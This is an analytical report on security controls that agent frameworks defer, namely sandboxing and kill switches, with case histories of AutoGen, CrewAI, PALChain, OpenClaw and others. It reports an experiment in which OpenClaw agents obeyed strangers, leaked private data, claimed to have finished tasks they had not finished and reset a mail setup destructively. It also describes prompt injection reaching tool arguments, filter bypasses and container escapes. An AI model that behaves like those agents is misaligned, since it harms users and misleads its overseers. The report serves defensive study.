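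A filter is often the right repair. The usual way to fix path traversal is to check the path, and sandboxing the agent's commands does not fix a login page that fails to check credentials. Sandboxing is most clearly relevant to the 48 code injections and 7 command injections, so 55 is a fairer denominator than 221. Attackers could bypass 24 of the 93 filters, or about 26%, which is close to the 27% failure rate for all attempted fixes. Filters are weakest when the input is a program, as LangChain's developers found when they tried to filter Python code written by a model.

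The table also counts only remedies for reported flaws. Shen and colleagues note that many developers had offered deployment in containers on their own initiative, which the table would not count. An application that ran all code in a strong sandbox from the start might have had fewer vulnerabilities to report, and so contributed less to the sample.

Isolation also has practical limits. A service with millions of users can't realistically start a new container for every session. Containers suit tasks such as data analysis better than tasks that must change a live database or operate someone's phone, and somebody still has to decide whether the container may connect to the internet. The two isolated environments are consistent with developers putting off sandboxes, but the study did not record whether anyone had asked for or planned one.

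### How far the counts can be trusted

Shen and colleagues chose the 60-day threshold using their security expertise and acknowledge that others might choose differently. A 50-day threshold would reduce the number of fast fixes from 133 to about 119 but would not change the number of unmitigated cases, which is 62. The study labels fixes within 60 days "high-priority" and later ones "low-priority", but speed is a poor guide to priority because a developer may fix a trivial flaw in an afternoon and spend three months on an urgent one.

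The sample covers popular projects, which probably have more people available to fix problems than less popular ones do. An issue titled "Ask before sending email" would not match the two search words the study names, so the search is better at finding flaws than requests for controls. The researchers labelled the cases by hand but do not report how often independent labellers agreed. They had no comparison group of ordinary software, so the study can't show whether leaving 28% of vulnerabilities unmitigated is unusual. The flaws the study describes in detail have catalogue numbers from 2023 and 2024, and agent software has changed a great deal since then.

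### Admitted debt in language-model software

Studies of code comments could help identify deferred controls, because developers use comments to say what they left undone. So far, these studies have not used security as a category.

Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, searched Python files from January 2024 that used language-model services or LangChain. They found 6,042 admissions of debt, about 1.8% of the comments they examined, and classified a sample of 998. They defined five types specific to language models:

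- prompts (66 comments);
- model settings, such as the one that controls randomness (45);
- integration with frameworks (43);
- the cost of using models (21);
- fine-tuning and examples for the model to learn from (6).

The other 817 comments fell outside these types, and some of them may concern security.

Selvanayagam and colleagues compared 159 repositories of language-model software with 159 older machine-learning projects and 159 ordinary projects. Their detector flagged 3.95% of the comments in the language-model repositories as admitted technical debt, close to the 4.10% in the machine-learning projects. They added three categories to an existing list of debt types: workarounds for faults in model software, waits for updates to other libraries, and postponed hardware optimisation. The extended list has no security category, so a comment such as "TODO: ask the user before sending" would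 probably be classed as "new feature", the category for missing features that developers put off.

They also used the Kaplan-Meier method to measure how long admitted debt lasts. In language-model projects the median was 553 days. Developers eventually removed 49.1% of the admissions but only 4.2% of the first admissions in each file, which suggests that early shortcuts are especially likely to stay. When the researchers read 377 flagged comments, they found that 166 (44%) were not debt. If that rate applies throughout, the true share of admitted debt is closer to 2.2% than 3.95%. The survival figures come from the same detector, so they partly measure how long ordinary comments last.

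There are no results yet for agent frameworks. In *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks*, Shany, Sridhar and Vaidhyanathan (2026) state that no study has examined self-admitted debt in agentic systems. Their paper is a registered report, which sets out a study's methods before the results are known. They plan to classify comments in AutoGen, LangGraph, Agno, Google ADK and SmolAgents and to test whether frameworks with more admitted debt use more energy. The plan allows for new kinds of debt specific to agents but does not mention a security category. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) do discuss security in *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*. They map 31 known kinds of AI debt to problems that could arise in agents, such as inconsistent memory and unsafe autonomous decisions, but the mapping is conceptual and they do not count debts in real repositories.

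A study of code comments would probably miss many deferred controls, even if it had a security category. Developers usually put comments next to the relevant code, and a kill switch that nobody has started building has no code. Its absence is more likely to be recorded in an issue tracker or on a roadmap.

### Advisories as a sign of later costs

Security debt creates work for deployers, and some of it becomes visible when maintainers publish an advisory. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language-model software. Its breakdown by package registry has 296 entries, perhaps because one advisory covers two registries. Of these entries, 192 are rated high or critical severity, and 59 had no fix when the data was collected. Even if no one has attacked the system, a deployer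 who receives one of these advisories has to work out whether it applies, upgrade or find a workaround, and perhaps look for signs of an attack.

To see how the flaws arose, the researchers randomly sampled 100 advisories for packages with a clear or possible link to language models and labelled them using a list of ten risks from OWASP, a software security foundation. The most common label was supply chain, meaning risks from outside models, data, tools or dependencies, which applied to 44 advisories. Excessive agency, or giving a model too much autonomy or too many permissions, applied to 20, and prompt injection to 18. Ten advisories were labelled with both excessive agency and prompt injection. In one of them, an attacker's text influenced the arguments the model gave to a tool, and the system passed those arguments on to be executed. An approval step or narrower permissions might have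 stopped that attack.

The programming errors were familiar ones, such as command injection and missing authentication. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding weakness specific to language models, so a developer could have fixed many of these flaws without adding any of the controls discussed here.

None of this establishes that postponed controls caused the 20 cases of excessive agency, because the researchers did not check whether the maintainers had earlier received a request for a control or put one off. They also did not measure attacks or financial losses. Finding out which advisories resulted from a deferral would require tracing each one back through the project's tracker.

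### Hard cases for the metaphor

Martinez and colleagues allow for unintentional security debt, which depends on what a system needs and not on what anyone promised. A framework without a kill switch can therefore carry security debt even if its maintainers never said it would have one. However, a general-purpose library has no single use, and its maintainers can't know everyone's needs. If they advertise it for unattended work in production, it is reasonable to hold them to the controls that such work requires. Otherwise the debt begins with the deployer who uses it that way without adding a way to stop it. In either case, the maintainers haven't deferred the control, because they never recognised it as relevant. *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* describes a related problem at Red Hat, which distributes open-source software and may carry security debt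 that began in other people's projects.

The debt metaphor is more misleading when users bear the losses. Martinez and colleagues quote a standard definition of technical debt that limits its effects to internal qualities of the software, mainly how easily developers can maintain and change it. Under that definition, the shortcut slows down the developers who took it, or their successors. With the invented figures above, a six-month delay would cost the maintainers $4,000 and the deployers $30,000. Some of those losses would fall on people such as the bookkeeper's customers, who have never heard of the framework. When maintainers say they are "taking on some debt", they may be imposing it on other people. Any estimate of the debt should therefore list the maintainers' costs separately from everyone else's, since a single total would hide how little of it the people deciding on the delay pay.

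Finally, maintainers may abandon a project before they add the control. The interest on ordinary technical debt is the extra work it causes developers, so it stops when nobody works on the code any more. Security debt puts users at risk for as long as they run the software, and the risk may grow because newly discovered flaws no longer get fixes. Nobody is obliged to add the missing control. Deployers can maintain their own copy, run the agent in an external sandbox or move to another framework, but each of them has to do that work separately. In measurements of waiting times, abandonment is a competing outcome, like rejection. Shen and colleagues do not say how many of the 52 reports that developers ignored or disputed came from projects that were already inactive.

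## Sandboxing

The operating system, or something else outside the code, usually enforces a sandbox's limits on files, processes and network addresses, so the limits apply even if the code is malicious or nobody has read it. This suits agent frameworks, which often run commands that a model has just written. Yet the developers in Shen and colleagues' study added filters 93 times and added an isolated environment only twice. The histories of four projects show that three had a sandbox fairly early but put off turning it on by default or refusing to run code without it.

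### How a sandbox differs from a filter

Agent frameworks commonly use containers as sandboxes, and Docker is the best-known software for running them. The programs in a container share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, but the kernel gives them their own files, process list and network connections. A script in a container can't open passwords saved on the host unless someone has put them in the container.

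An input filter checks a script before it runs, and a script that gets past the filter runs with all the permissions of the framework's own process. Developers who rely on a filter have to foresee how a script could do harm, but to sandbox the script they only have to decide what it needs to access.

Path checks restrict which file locations code can access. OpenClaw's developers have collected theirs in a library called fs-safe, which lets a plugin write inside its own workspace but not outside it. *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading* states that the library "is not a sandbox". It catches mistakes in code that uses it, but a plugin with permission to run shell commands can access files without going through it.

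A container with full network access restricts which files and processes a script can reach, but not which network addresses. The script could still send the sales reports to a stranger or contact other machines in the office. Checking each web address beforehand only partly prevents this. OpenClaw's developers explain that the checker looks up which machine an address points to, the program that fetches the page looks it up again, and the answer can change in between. They therefore route outgoing traffic through a proxy, a relay that can refuse a connection as a program tries to make it, though they warn that some kinds of traffic can bypass this routing. Cutting off network access entirely is simpler and stricter than using a proxy.

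### Three questions to ask of each project

To decide what a project has deferred, a researcher needs to know whether a sandbox exists, whether it is on by default, and what happens when it is unavailable.

If a framework has no sandbox, the deployer has to build one around the whole agent. If it has one that is off by default, only careful deployers will use it. Even a sandbox that is turned on may be unavailable, because a container needs Docker, which may be missing or may have stopped. The framework can then "fail closed" by refusing to run the code, or "fail open" by running it with less protection. Failing open without a message is the worst case for the bookkeeper's firm, which may go on trusting a sandbox that is no longer there.

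### AutoGen: a new default in January 2024

AutoGen has a type of agent that runs code written by other agents, and this ability was on by default. Before version 0.2.8, the code ran wherever AutoGen was running, usually on the developer's own computer. AutoGen could already sandbox the code in Docker, but developers had to turn this option on.

In January 2024, AutoGen 0.2.8 made Docker the default for running generated code, a change the maintainers had announced in the release notes for 0.2.7. Microsoft explained that new users in particular could easily overlook the risk of running generated code locally. The new default failed closed, so if Docker wasn't running, AutoGen raised an error and the developer had to start Docker or explicitly choose local execution. Microsoft called this a breaking change because existing programs could now stop with an error. It also provided a single setting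 that turned the requirement off for every agent, because people trying AutoGen for the first time might not care about isolation.

The recorded deferral lasted one release, from the notice in 0.2.7 to the change in 0.2.8. Developers had gone without the safer default for longer, but neither document shows when the maintainers first thought Docker should be the default.

A later generation of AutoGen partly reversed this change. Microsoft's reference page *autogen_ext.code_executors* describes a helper function that runs code in Docker if it is available. If it isn't, the function runs the code locally with a warning, where version 0.2.8 would have returned an error. The warning may be enough for someone watching the screen, but it does little when an agent works overnight and the code finishes before anyone reads the log. Developers who select Docker themselves don't depend on the helper,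 so this is not a complete return to the old default.

### CrewAI: a weak substitute for Docker

CrewAI's code execution was opt-in, and once a developer enabled it, the code interpreter was meant to run Python in a Docker container. When the tool couldn't reach Docker, it fell back to SandboxPython, which blocked scripts from loading certain Python modules, or packages of ready-made code. Despite its name, SandboxPython was a filter that depended on a complete list of dangerous modules. The list was incomplete, so a script could use a module it omitted to escape the restrictions.

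The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and software makers disclose vulnerabilities, notified CrewAI on 5 January 2026 and published its note, *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), on 30 March. CrewAI replied that its documentation described the fallback and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. But it acknowledged that a "silent fallback" could leave code less isolated than users expected. It also said it was evaluating an option to fail closed, so failing closed counted as a deferred control from that point.

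CrewAI never announced such an option. CrewAI's *Changelog* shows that version 1.14.0, released on 7 April, removed the code interpreter and deprecated the settings for code execution. Version 1.14.3, released on 25 April, added tools for E2B and Daytona, two outside services that run code in sandboxes. In a statement dated 20 May, CrewAI told CERT/CC that it had removed both the container and its fallback, and that users should use external sandboxes such as these.

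The removal came 92 days after CERT/CC notified CrewAI. CrewAI had acknowledged the problem by 30 March, so the deferral lasted between 8 and 92 days, depending on when the maintainers first acknowledged it during the private discussions. The median fix in Shen and colleagues' study took 11 days.

Removing the tool ended the risk of an unnoticed fallback for everyone who upgraded, but it also left sandboxing to deployers. A firm that wants its CrewAI agent to run code must now choose, connect and maintain a sandbox. If another company hosts the sandbox, that company's machines will process the firm's data.

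The same note covered two flaws in how CrewAI's tools handled file locations and web addresses. CrewAI fixed them with path and address checks, a natural choice because the tools need to open some files and addresses. On 26 June it released a further fix for web-scraping tools. Redirects, which forward a request from one address to another, had made it possible to bypass such protection.

### PALChain: filters and a change of package

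PALChain is a LangChain component that answers a question by having a model write a short Python program and then running it. This can be more reliable for arithmetic word problems than asking the model to calculate. But anyone who can influence the question can influence the program, and PALChain ran the program with the application's permissions.

LangChain's developers responded with a filter that rejected dangerous Python. Python usually offers several routes to the same function, so researchers found ways around the filter, and the developers patched it repeatedly. In July 2023 they moved PALChain out of the main library and into an experimental package whose security they disclaimed. The CVE catalogue lists further bypasses in that package from October 2023 and February 2024, each of which got around the previous fix.

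None of these repairs put the generated program in a sandbox. Moving PALChain out of the main library did protect developers who had installed LangChain for other purposes, because they no longer received the risky code. Developers who still wanted PALChain got the same component under a clearer label and were responsible for isolating it.

### OpenClaw: opt-in from January 2026 onward

OpenClaw had a container sandbox by the end of January 2026. According to the 31 January version of its *Sandboxing* (2026), the owner could put every conversation in a container or only those outside the main one, such as group chats. If the owner did neither, tools ran on the host computer. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which examines OpenClaw's code as of February, the agent's abilities on the host include running shell commands, controlling a browser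 and executing programs.

The setting that determined where commands ran defaulted to "sandbox", but the sandbox was off. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* page warned that with the sandbox off, commands ran directly on the host, with no container and no request for approval. An owner who read the setting but not the warning could reasonably have believed that the agent was confined.

Release 2026.2.22, in late February, corrected this. The code change, OpenClaw's *Exec*, makes a command fail if the owner has explicitly asked for the sandbox and none is running. The release notes for OpenClaw (2026) list it among dozens of security fixes. Owners who had configured nothing still got no container, but the rules for running on the host now applied to their commands. By default, those rules let listed commands run and required approval for others, according to the *Exec tool* page.

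OpenClaw's developers were also repairing the container itself. NVD's *CVE-2026-27002 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in versions before 2026.2.15 that allowed dangerous Docker options, which could let code escape the container. An example in the January documentation gave sandboxed code access to the socket through which programs control Docker, which largely defeats the purpose of sandboxing. By July, OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* page described a block on sharing that socket, system folders and common credential locations with the container. However, the default separation between conversations had become weaker. In January each conversation got its own container, but by July all of an agent's conversations shared one unless the owner chose otherwise.

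OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, which the developers wrote after the February fix, still describes sandboxing as off by default and commands as running on the host without prompts. The stated reason is that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one trusted operator. The maintainers do not present this as a gap to close later, so sandboxing counts as an opt-in control, not a deferral. The misleading fallback was a defect, which they fixed.

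| Software | Sandbox exists | On by default | If the sandbox is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen before 0.2.8 | Yes | No | Code normally ran locally anyway |
| AutoGen 0.2.8 | Yes | Yes | Error |
| AutoGen's later helper function | Yes | Yes, where Docker is available | Runs locally with a warning |
| CrewAI before 1.14.0 | Yes | Yes, once code execution was on | Weak substitute, without a clear warning |
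| CrewAI from 1.14.3 | Through outside services | No, the developer adds one | Depends on the developer's setup |
| PALChain | No | – | – |
| OpenClaw before 2026.2.22 | Yes | No | Runs on the host, even if the owner asked for the sandbox |
| OpenClaw from 2026.2.22 | Yes | No | Error if the owner asked for the sandbox |

A survey that recorded only whether each project had a sandbox would show no change in AutoGen, although its versions worked quite differently for developers without Docker. Four projects are too few to show how common any of these arrangements is, and three were included because someone had published a vulnerability or a dispute about them.

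### Do results without a sandbox describe the product?

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a test of six OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and shell access. For two weeks in February, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail, mostly through Discord, a chat service where people other than an agent's owner could also give it instructions. The paper describes eleven failures, including cases where agents obeyed strangers, disclosed private information and reported finishing tasks they had not finished. In one case, someone who was not the owner asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its whole local mail setup and lost access to its account.

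Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, objected in the project's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, written around the end of April, that the researchers had used administrator rights and broad shell access, with guardrails disabled and no sandbox, and had then presented the results as what users get "out of the box". He also argued that OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person per agent. If an owner shares an agent with people they don't trust, those people share its access to tools, which he regards as part of the design and not a hidden flaw.

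Shapira and colleagues accepted some of this in a later version of their paper. They state that the unrestricted shell access was "in contrast to the default settings", that they had not followed OpenClaw's security recommendations, and that their arrangement is best considered "homebrewed". The February version's description of the setup includes none of these statements. In the later version, they also say that their purpose was to show how quickly autonomy and delegation can create weaknesses, not to criticise an unfinished product. A single counterexample is enough for that purpose, and they did not try to estimate how often failures occur.

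OpenClaw's documentation supports only part of Steinberger's complaint. Giving some of the agents administrator rights and letting strangers give the agents instructions were departures from an ordinary installation. But OpenClaw's sandbox was off by default throughout the study, and commands ran on the host without approval, so the missing sandbox was consistent with an ordinary installation. The researchers may even have conceded too much about shell access, since an agent on a default installation could already run commands with its owner's ordinary rights.

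The experiment was safer than a default installation in one respect. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a cloud provider's hardware, whereas an agent on someone's laptop would by default have access to all their files and credentials. This is why Shapira and colleagues could describe their agents as sandboxed while Steinberger said there was no sandboxing. The virtual machine protected the researchers' own computers from the agents, but it did not protect an agent's mail account or memory from the agent's own commands. OpenClaw's sandbox comes closer to providing that second kind of protection.

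It is also unclear how much that sandbox would have changed. By default, a sandboxed command has no network connection, so an agent could not have used a command-line mail program. This would have prevented both the reset and the useful work. If the owner had enabled network access and put the mail program in the container, the agent could still have reset it. A container would have been more useful against commands that damaged the rest of the machine. It does not verify who is giving instructions, so the cases in which agents obeyed the wrong person were mainly failures of identity checks.

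The results do not show what one careful owner should expect, and headlines that suggested otherwise were misleading. But it is hard to dismiss them on the grounds that the sandbox was off, because the maintainers ship OpenClaw that way. The remaining disagreement is about how people use it. If many owners put their agents in group chats and never change the defaults, the experiment resembles ordinary use more than Steinberger allows, but neither side offers figures on how many do. Researchers could at least separate the effect of the sandbox from the effect of the other choices by repeating the attacks on three sets of agents: one as tested, one with default settings, and one with every conversation in a sandbox.

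OpenClaw 2026.2.24, released days after the paper, added a check that flags installations several people seem to be using and recommends a sandbox for every conversation (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention the paper, so the timing may be a coincidence.

### What containers cost

A container takes time to start, and AutoGen 0.2.8 started a new one for each round of code execution and shut it down afterwards. If starting a container took one second and the bookkeeper's agent ran 40 commands, a new container for each command would add 40 seconds, while one container for the whole task would add one second. But a reused container keeps the files and running programs left behind by earlier commands, and if several conversations share it, something harmful that arrives in one can affect the others. OpenClaw lets the owner choose between a container for each conversation, one for each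 agent and one for everybody.

Memory matters more than time when a service has many users at once. If every open container needed 100 megabytes, one user on a laptop would hardly notice, but a service with 10,000 open sessions would need about a terabyte. The company running it could close idle containers and restart them later, which would slow replies, or let customers share containers, which would weaken isolation. A container per session is therefore a much easier default for a personal assistant than for a large service, yet OpenClaw, the personal assistant among these projects, leaves its sandbox off.

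One reason for deferring sandboxing may be the work of setting it up. OpenClaw's instructions require the owner to install Docker and build an image, the template Docker uses to make containers. The default image contains Python but not Node, which some of OpenClaw's add-on skills need. To install Node when the container is created, the owner has to give up three of the sandbox's protections by allowing network access, making the system files writable and running as the administrator. Preparing a custom image instead is safer but too difficult for many people who just want an assistant. The container also doesn't inherit the passwords and access keys stored in the host's environment, so the owner has to supply the ones a skill needs.

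Tasks meant to change the host are the hardest to sandbox. An assistant that tidies the bookkeeper's downloads folder needs access to that folder, and one that installs a printer driver needs far more. OpenClaw lets the owner share chosen folders with the container, preferably as read-only, or allow particular commands to run outside it. Each exception is reasonable by itself, but a sandbox with enough exceptions protects very little. Steinberger writes that some of OpenClaw's security work took features away from regular users, mostly to guard against threats from shared use that most of them would never face.

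All containers on a machine share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape from any of them, however they are configured. OpenClaw's documentation says its sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary" but materially limits the damage, which is a counterargument when maintainers say incomplete protection isn't worth having. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it isolates code more strongly, but it usually uses more memory and starts more slowly.

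### Projects that shipped a sandbox early

OpenAI released Codex CLI, its open-source command-line coding agent, in April 2025 with a built-in sandbox on macOS. In the mode that let the agent work without asking for approval, commands had no network access and could write only to the project folder and a few temporary locations. The first version had no built-in sandbox on Linux, where OpenAI recommended running the tool in a Docker container. OpenAI later added support for Linux's own restrictions.

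Several things made sandboxing feasible for Codex CLI. Apple's operating system includes a mechanism for restricting programs, so users had nothing to install and no image to build. Codex CLI runs on one person's computer, so it doesn't have to handle many users at once. Most important, programmers keep their work in a project folder and can do much of it offline, so the sandbox rarely blocks what they want to do. An assistant that answers email and manages a calendar has no equivalent folder that a sandbox could confine it to.

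Even a sandbox that comes with the operating system can fail to start. According to OpenClaw, Codex's sandbox won't start inside an OpenClaw container on some Linux machines because the system forbids a feature it relies on. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can also use restrictions built into the operating system, but the user has to turn them on. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, according to its documentation, though users can change this to an error. AutoGen's later helper function makes the same compromise, which suggests that failing open appeals to large companies as well as to small volunteer projects.

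SynthOrg ran common tools in a restricted process and offered an optional container for running code, which kept the lower-overhead protection on and reserved the heavier one for the riskiest work. NanoClaw, an alternative to OpenClaw, has made isolation its selling point. Docker announced that a single command could run NanoClaw inside its microVMs, which are small, fast-starting virtual machines. Docker, which has a commercial interest in the arrangement, said NanoClaw had been downloaded more than 100,000 times since its launch the month before. That figure doesn't show how many people use the sandbox, but it suggests that some users will choose an agent partly for its isolation if someone else has set up the sandbox.

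## Stopping a running agent

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, but the agent keeps running inside it until it finishes, fails or is stopped. If the bookkeeper's agent starts emailing the wrong customers from a container with network access, it will continue down the list. To stop it, the bookkeeper needs a kill switch, but people use that term for at least five different operations.

### Five things called a kill switch

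| Operation | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling one run | The agent's loop for one task | Calls in flight, queued jobs, and sub-agents that the cancellation does not reach |
| Pausing with saved state | The loop, until somebody resumes it | Calls in flight, and sub-agents that ignore the pause |
| Terminating the process | Every agent inside that process | Requests that other servers have already received, sub-agents in other processes, and queued jobs that start again after a restart |
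| Revoking credentials | Later calls that need those credentials | Calls in flight, local commands, and tools with other credentials |
| Halting every agent at once | Every run the system has on its list | Calls in flight, and any agent missing from the list |

Calls in flight appear in every row, partly because many frameworks, like Strands Agents, only signal an agent to stop at its next check. awakenworks, which maintains a Rust library, warns that its cancel function "does not abort any running task". Many agent frameworks use Python, where stopping work by force is difficult. In *Cancel running work in ProcessPoolExecutor*, a discussion on Python's forum, a developer explains that it can't be done "safely and reliably with threads", a common way to run several jobs inside one process. A tool that runs in its own process is easier to stop because the operating system can kill that process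 at any moment.

Even if the framework abandons a call, the remote server may keep processing it. In *How to cancel or stop an in-flight agent invocation*, rohan-kavari asked how to cancel a query in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). Another developer replied that their first attempt had only stopped reading the answer, while Google's Gemini model kept generating it and the charges continued. Their second attempt used a two-way connection to the model, and closing it stopped Gemini.

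Stop buttons can mislead users in the same way. In *How to cancel a run correct !!*, whatCanIsay321 reported that the stop function in a LangChain web client disconnected the web page but left the agent running on the server. LangChain's *stop*, a reference page for a newer client, states that stopping now cancels the run on the server by default. Slack's stop button for agents only sends a message to the app behind the agent, and the app must end the work itself, according to Slack's *agent_session_stopped*.

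A cancel command can also miss jobs that are waiting. In *Cancel Running Workflow Execution via n8n API*, a thread about the automation tool n8n, one contributor proposed a cancel call that seemed to cover only running jobs. A user pointed out that the jobs they needed to cancel spent most of their time waiting.

Saved state solves some of these problems but can introduce another. LangChain's *Durable execution* describes saving progress at key points so that a run can resume where it left off. LangGraph saves after each completed step. In *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, another forum member warned CxyZyr that if someone cancels a run in the middle of a step, LangGraph repeats that step on resuming. If the bookkeeper's agent had already sent an email during that step, it could send the same email again.

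Revoking credentials is cruder but often works, especially if the revoked key is for the model. Without the model, the agent can't choose its next action, although a command it has already started will keep running. But every other agent using the same key stops too.

### SynthOrg's shutdown procedure

SynthOrg's early design specification describes what happens when the process receives an order to stop, for example because someone has pressed Ctrl+C or stopped its Docker container:

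1. The engine sets a flag, which agents check between model calls and before each tool call.
2. It refuses new tasks.
3. It waits up to 30 seconds for agents to finish their current turn and exit.
4. It forces the cancellation of any agents still running and marks their tasks "interrupted".
5. It takes up to 5 seconds to save cost records, close connections to model providers and finish writing the logs.

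The whole procedure can take 35 seconds. By default, Docker kills a container 10 seconds after asking it to stop, so the last two steps may not run if the deployer keeps that setting.

Suppose 50 agents are running, each with one tool call in progress, when the stop order arrives. The agents check the flag before each tool call, so none should start another. But the 50 calls already in progress can still send emails, make payments or change files. If 40 of them finish during the 30-second wait, forced cancellation can prevent at most the other 10, and fewer if outside services have already received those requests, so between 40 and 50 calls would take effect. If each agent had three calls in progress, up to 150 could take effect.

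More calls can take effect while an operator decides whether to stop the agents than during the stopping procedure itself. If each of the 50 agents makes a call every 10 seconds, they make 300 calls during one minute of deliberation, six times the 50 calls in flight.

An interrupted model call may also cost money without returning an answer. SynthOrg's engine is meant to log each request before sending it, so that the records include at least the input cost.

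The specification allows interrupted tasks to be reassigned after a restart, either manually or automatically. This is sensible when someone restarts the server to install an update. But if the operator stopped the process because an attacker had taken control of an agent, automatic reassignment could restart the harmful task.

The specification leaves three other forms of shutdown for later. Immediate cancellation would skip the 30-second wait but lose more work. Another would let the current tool finish even after the 30 seconds, which would require a separate time limit for each tool. Both are listed as "future options" with no date. The third, "checkpoint and stop", would save each agent's full state so that it could resume after a restart, and is planned for one of the two milestones after the first product. Immediate cancellation is the strongest of the three in an emergency, but it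 can't recall a request that another company's server has already received.

### Users who asked for a way to stop

CrewAI users were asking for a stop function by late 2024. In *How to stop running crew in Enterprise?*, from 31 October 2024, a customer described a crew stuck in a loop while calling an image generator. The customer changed the budget limit on their OpenAI account, but CrewAI's dashboard still showed the crew running. Revoking the API keys stopped it. In *Cancel CrewAI Test*, Dominic_Norton (2024) asked on 6 December how to cancel a test that had been running for two hours.

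*Hung Crew won't complete* describes the longest case. Four of a crew's five agents had finished, but the fifth had been hung for almost two weeks, and the customer couldn't find a way to terminate it or do anything else in the environment. The customer had contacted CrewAI's support team and not heard back. A reply on the forum said that the Enterprise product couldn't be supported there and that the holidays would probably cause delays. The thread has no visible date, but the reply suggests it is from the end of 2024.

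These cases are weaker evidence about the open-source framework than they first appear, because at least two of them concern CrewAI Enterprise, the company's commercial service, where the customer can't simply end the process.

In the CrewAI forum thread *How to Gracefully Terminate Hierarchical Crew Execution on LLM Failure?*, a developer using the framework reported that their program raised an error when the model failed permanently, but the manager agent and its sub-agents kept running. The only person to reply had the same problem. They were restarting the whole Docker instance and wanted a "crewai flow stop" command. The forum listing dates the last post to 22 April 2025. Another user asked in May whether they could interrupt an agent and give it a new task, and the forum listed no replies.

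No maintainer in these threads agreed that the framework needed a stop function, so they are unanswered requests, not deferrals. According to CrewAI's changelog, version 1.7.0 (9 December 2025) added asynchronous crews, which should make it easier for developers to use Python's own cancellation, and version 1.14.5 (May 2026) added an option to restore a run from saved state. Neither change is the simple stop command the user wanted.

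Kasal, an application built on CrewAI, has a clearer record of the gap. In the issue *Add job stop/cancel functionality for running executions*, nehmetohmedb wrote that once a job starts, it "must complete or fail naturally". The issue proposes a stop button, a server command to end the CrewAI run, and new "stopping" and "cancelled" states. It gives the work medium priority and calls it "a quality-of-life improvement". That description fits cancelling a slow report, but understates the need to stop an agent that is emailing customer data to a stranger. The issue has no assignee or milestone. It records a deferral if nehmetohmedb had authority over Kasal's development when writing it.

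Microsoft's *Terminating Conversations Between Agents*, a guide to AutoGen 0.2, describes two ways to end a conversation, both of which the developer has to set up in advance. Microsoft's *AutoGen v0.4* (14 January 2025) announced a complete redesign. The maintainers acknowledged that users had struggled with "limited debugging and intervention functionality" and had asked for more control. AutoGen Studio, the framework's visual tool, now let users pause a conversation, redirect its agents and resume. The announcement doesn't show when the maintainers first accepted the need for this, so the length of the deferral is unknown.

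By June 2025, yingjiewei had asked AutoGen for a way to interrupt a long workflow from the keyboard (*Interrupt the flow at any stage with human input*). The reply pointed to ExternalTermination, which a developer can connect to a key press. Someone who counted only requests would record this as a missing control, even though at least part of it already existed and the user hadn't found it.

LangGraph's users asked later and mostly got instructions for building a stop function themselves. In *Cancel graph run*, the advice was to wrap the run in a Python task and cancel the task. pawel-twardziak (2025) added a link to a longer solution on 25 December. In *STOP*, the first recommendation was the cancel function in LangSmith Deployments, LangChain's platform for running agents. The user replied that their company didn't plan to use the platform, mainly because of the licensing cost, and then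 got advice on cancelling the task from their own server. That thread's last post was on 13 March 2026. In CxyZyr's thread, the forum member who had warned about repeated steps knew of no official function to force a running graph to stop.

LangGraph 1.2 added a way to "drain" a run, which stops it at the next boundary between steps and saves its state. NewReleases' *pypi langgraph 1.2.0a1* lists the feature in the notes for a test version from about 30 April 2026. According to LangChain's reference page, draining does not cancel work already running. LangChain's *abort* describes another new function that drops the run without waiting for that boundary, although the abort reaches steps in progress only when they next hand back control. The release notes don't link either change to the forum threads.

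| Framework | Dated request | Reply | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 31 October 2024 | No commitment in the threads | Asynchronous crews, 9 December 2025 |
| AutoGen | Feedback before January 2025 | Acknowledged on 14 January 2025 | Announced the same day |
| LangGraph | By 25 December 2025 | Use Python's cancellation or the hosted platform | Test version, about 30 April 2026 |

The gap is about 13 months for CrewAI and four for LangGraph, but the two aren't directly comparable because CrewAI's release only made cancellation easier to build, while LangGraph's added functions for stopping a run. LangChain had also told its users how to cancel a run before version 1.2, so for those months it left the control to deployers.

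Google's ADK supports cancelling a running agent in TypeScript, but a request for a stop control in the Python version was still awaiting review in April 2026. ADK's *Cancel agent runs* documents cancellation for version 1.0.0 of the TypeScript edition, covering model calls, tools and plugins. The Python request, limboinf's *Feature Request*, asked for a server command to end a conversation, citing infinite loops and wasted resources.

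### Frameworks with cancellation built in

AutoGen's redesigned version uses a cancellation token, an object that the developer passes to a team of agents at the start of a run. Calling the token's cancel function from elsewhere in the program stops the task immediately. Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams* warns that this may leave the team in an inconsistent state and recommends ExternalTermination for a graceful stop.

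AutoGen also has an experimental pause function, introduced in version 0.4.9, which calls a pause routine in each agent. That routine does nothing by default, so developers have to write the pausing behaviour for each custom agent. Otherwise, pressing a pause button could produce no error while the agents carry on working.

Eino, a framework for the Go programming language, gives developers more choice about when a cancelled agent stops. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes three modes, which stop the agent immediately, after the current model call, or after the current tool calls. The last two wait for a "safe point", which may never come if a tool is stuck. CloudWeGo advises developers to set a time limit, after which Eino cancels immediately.

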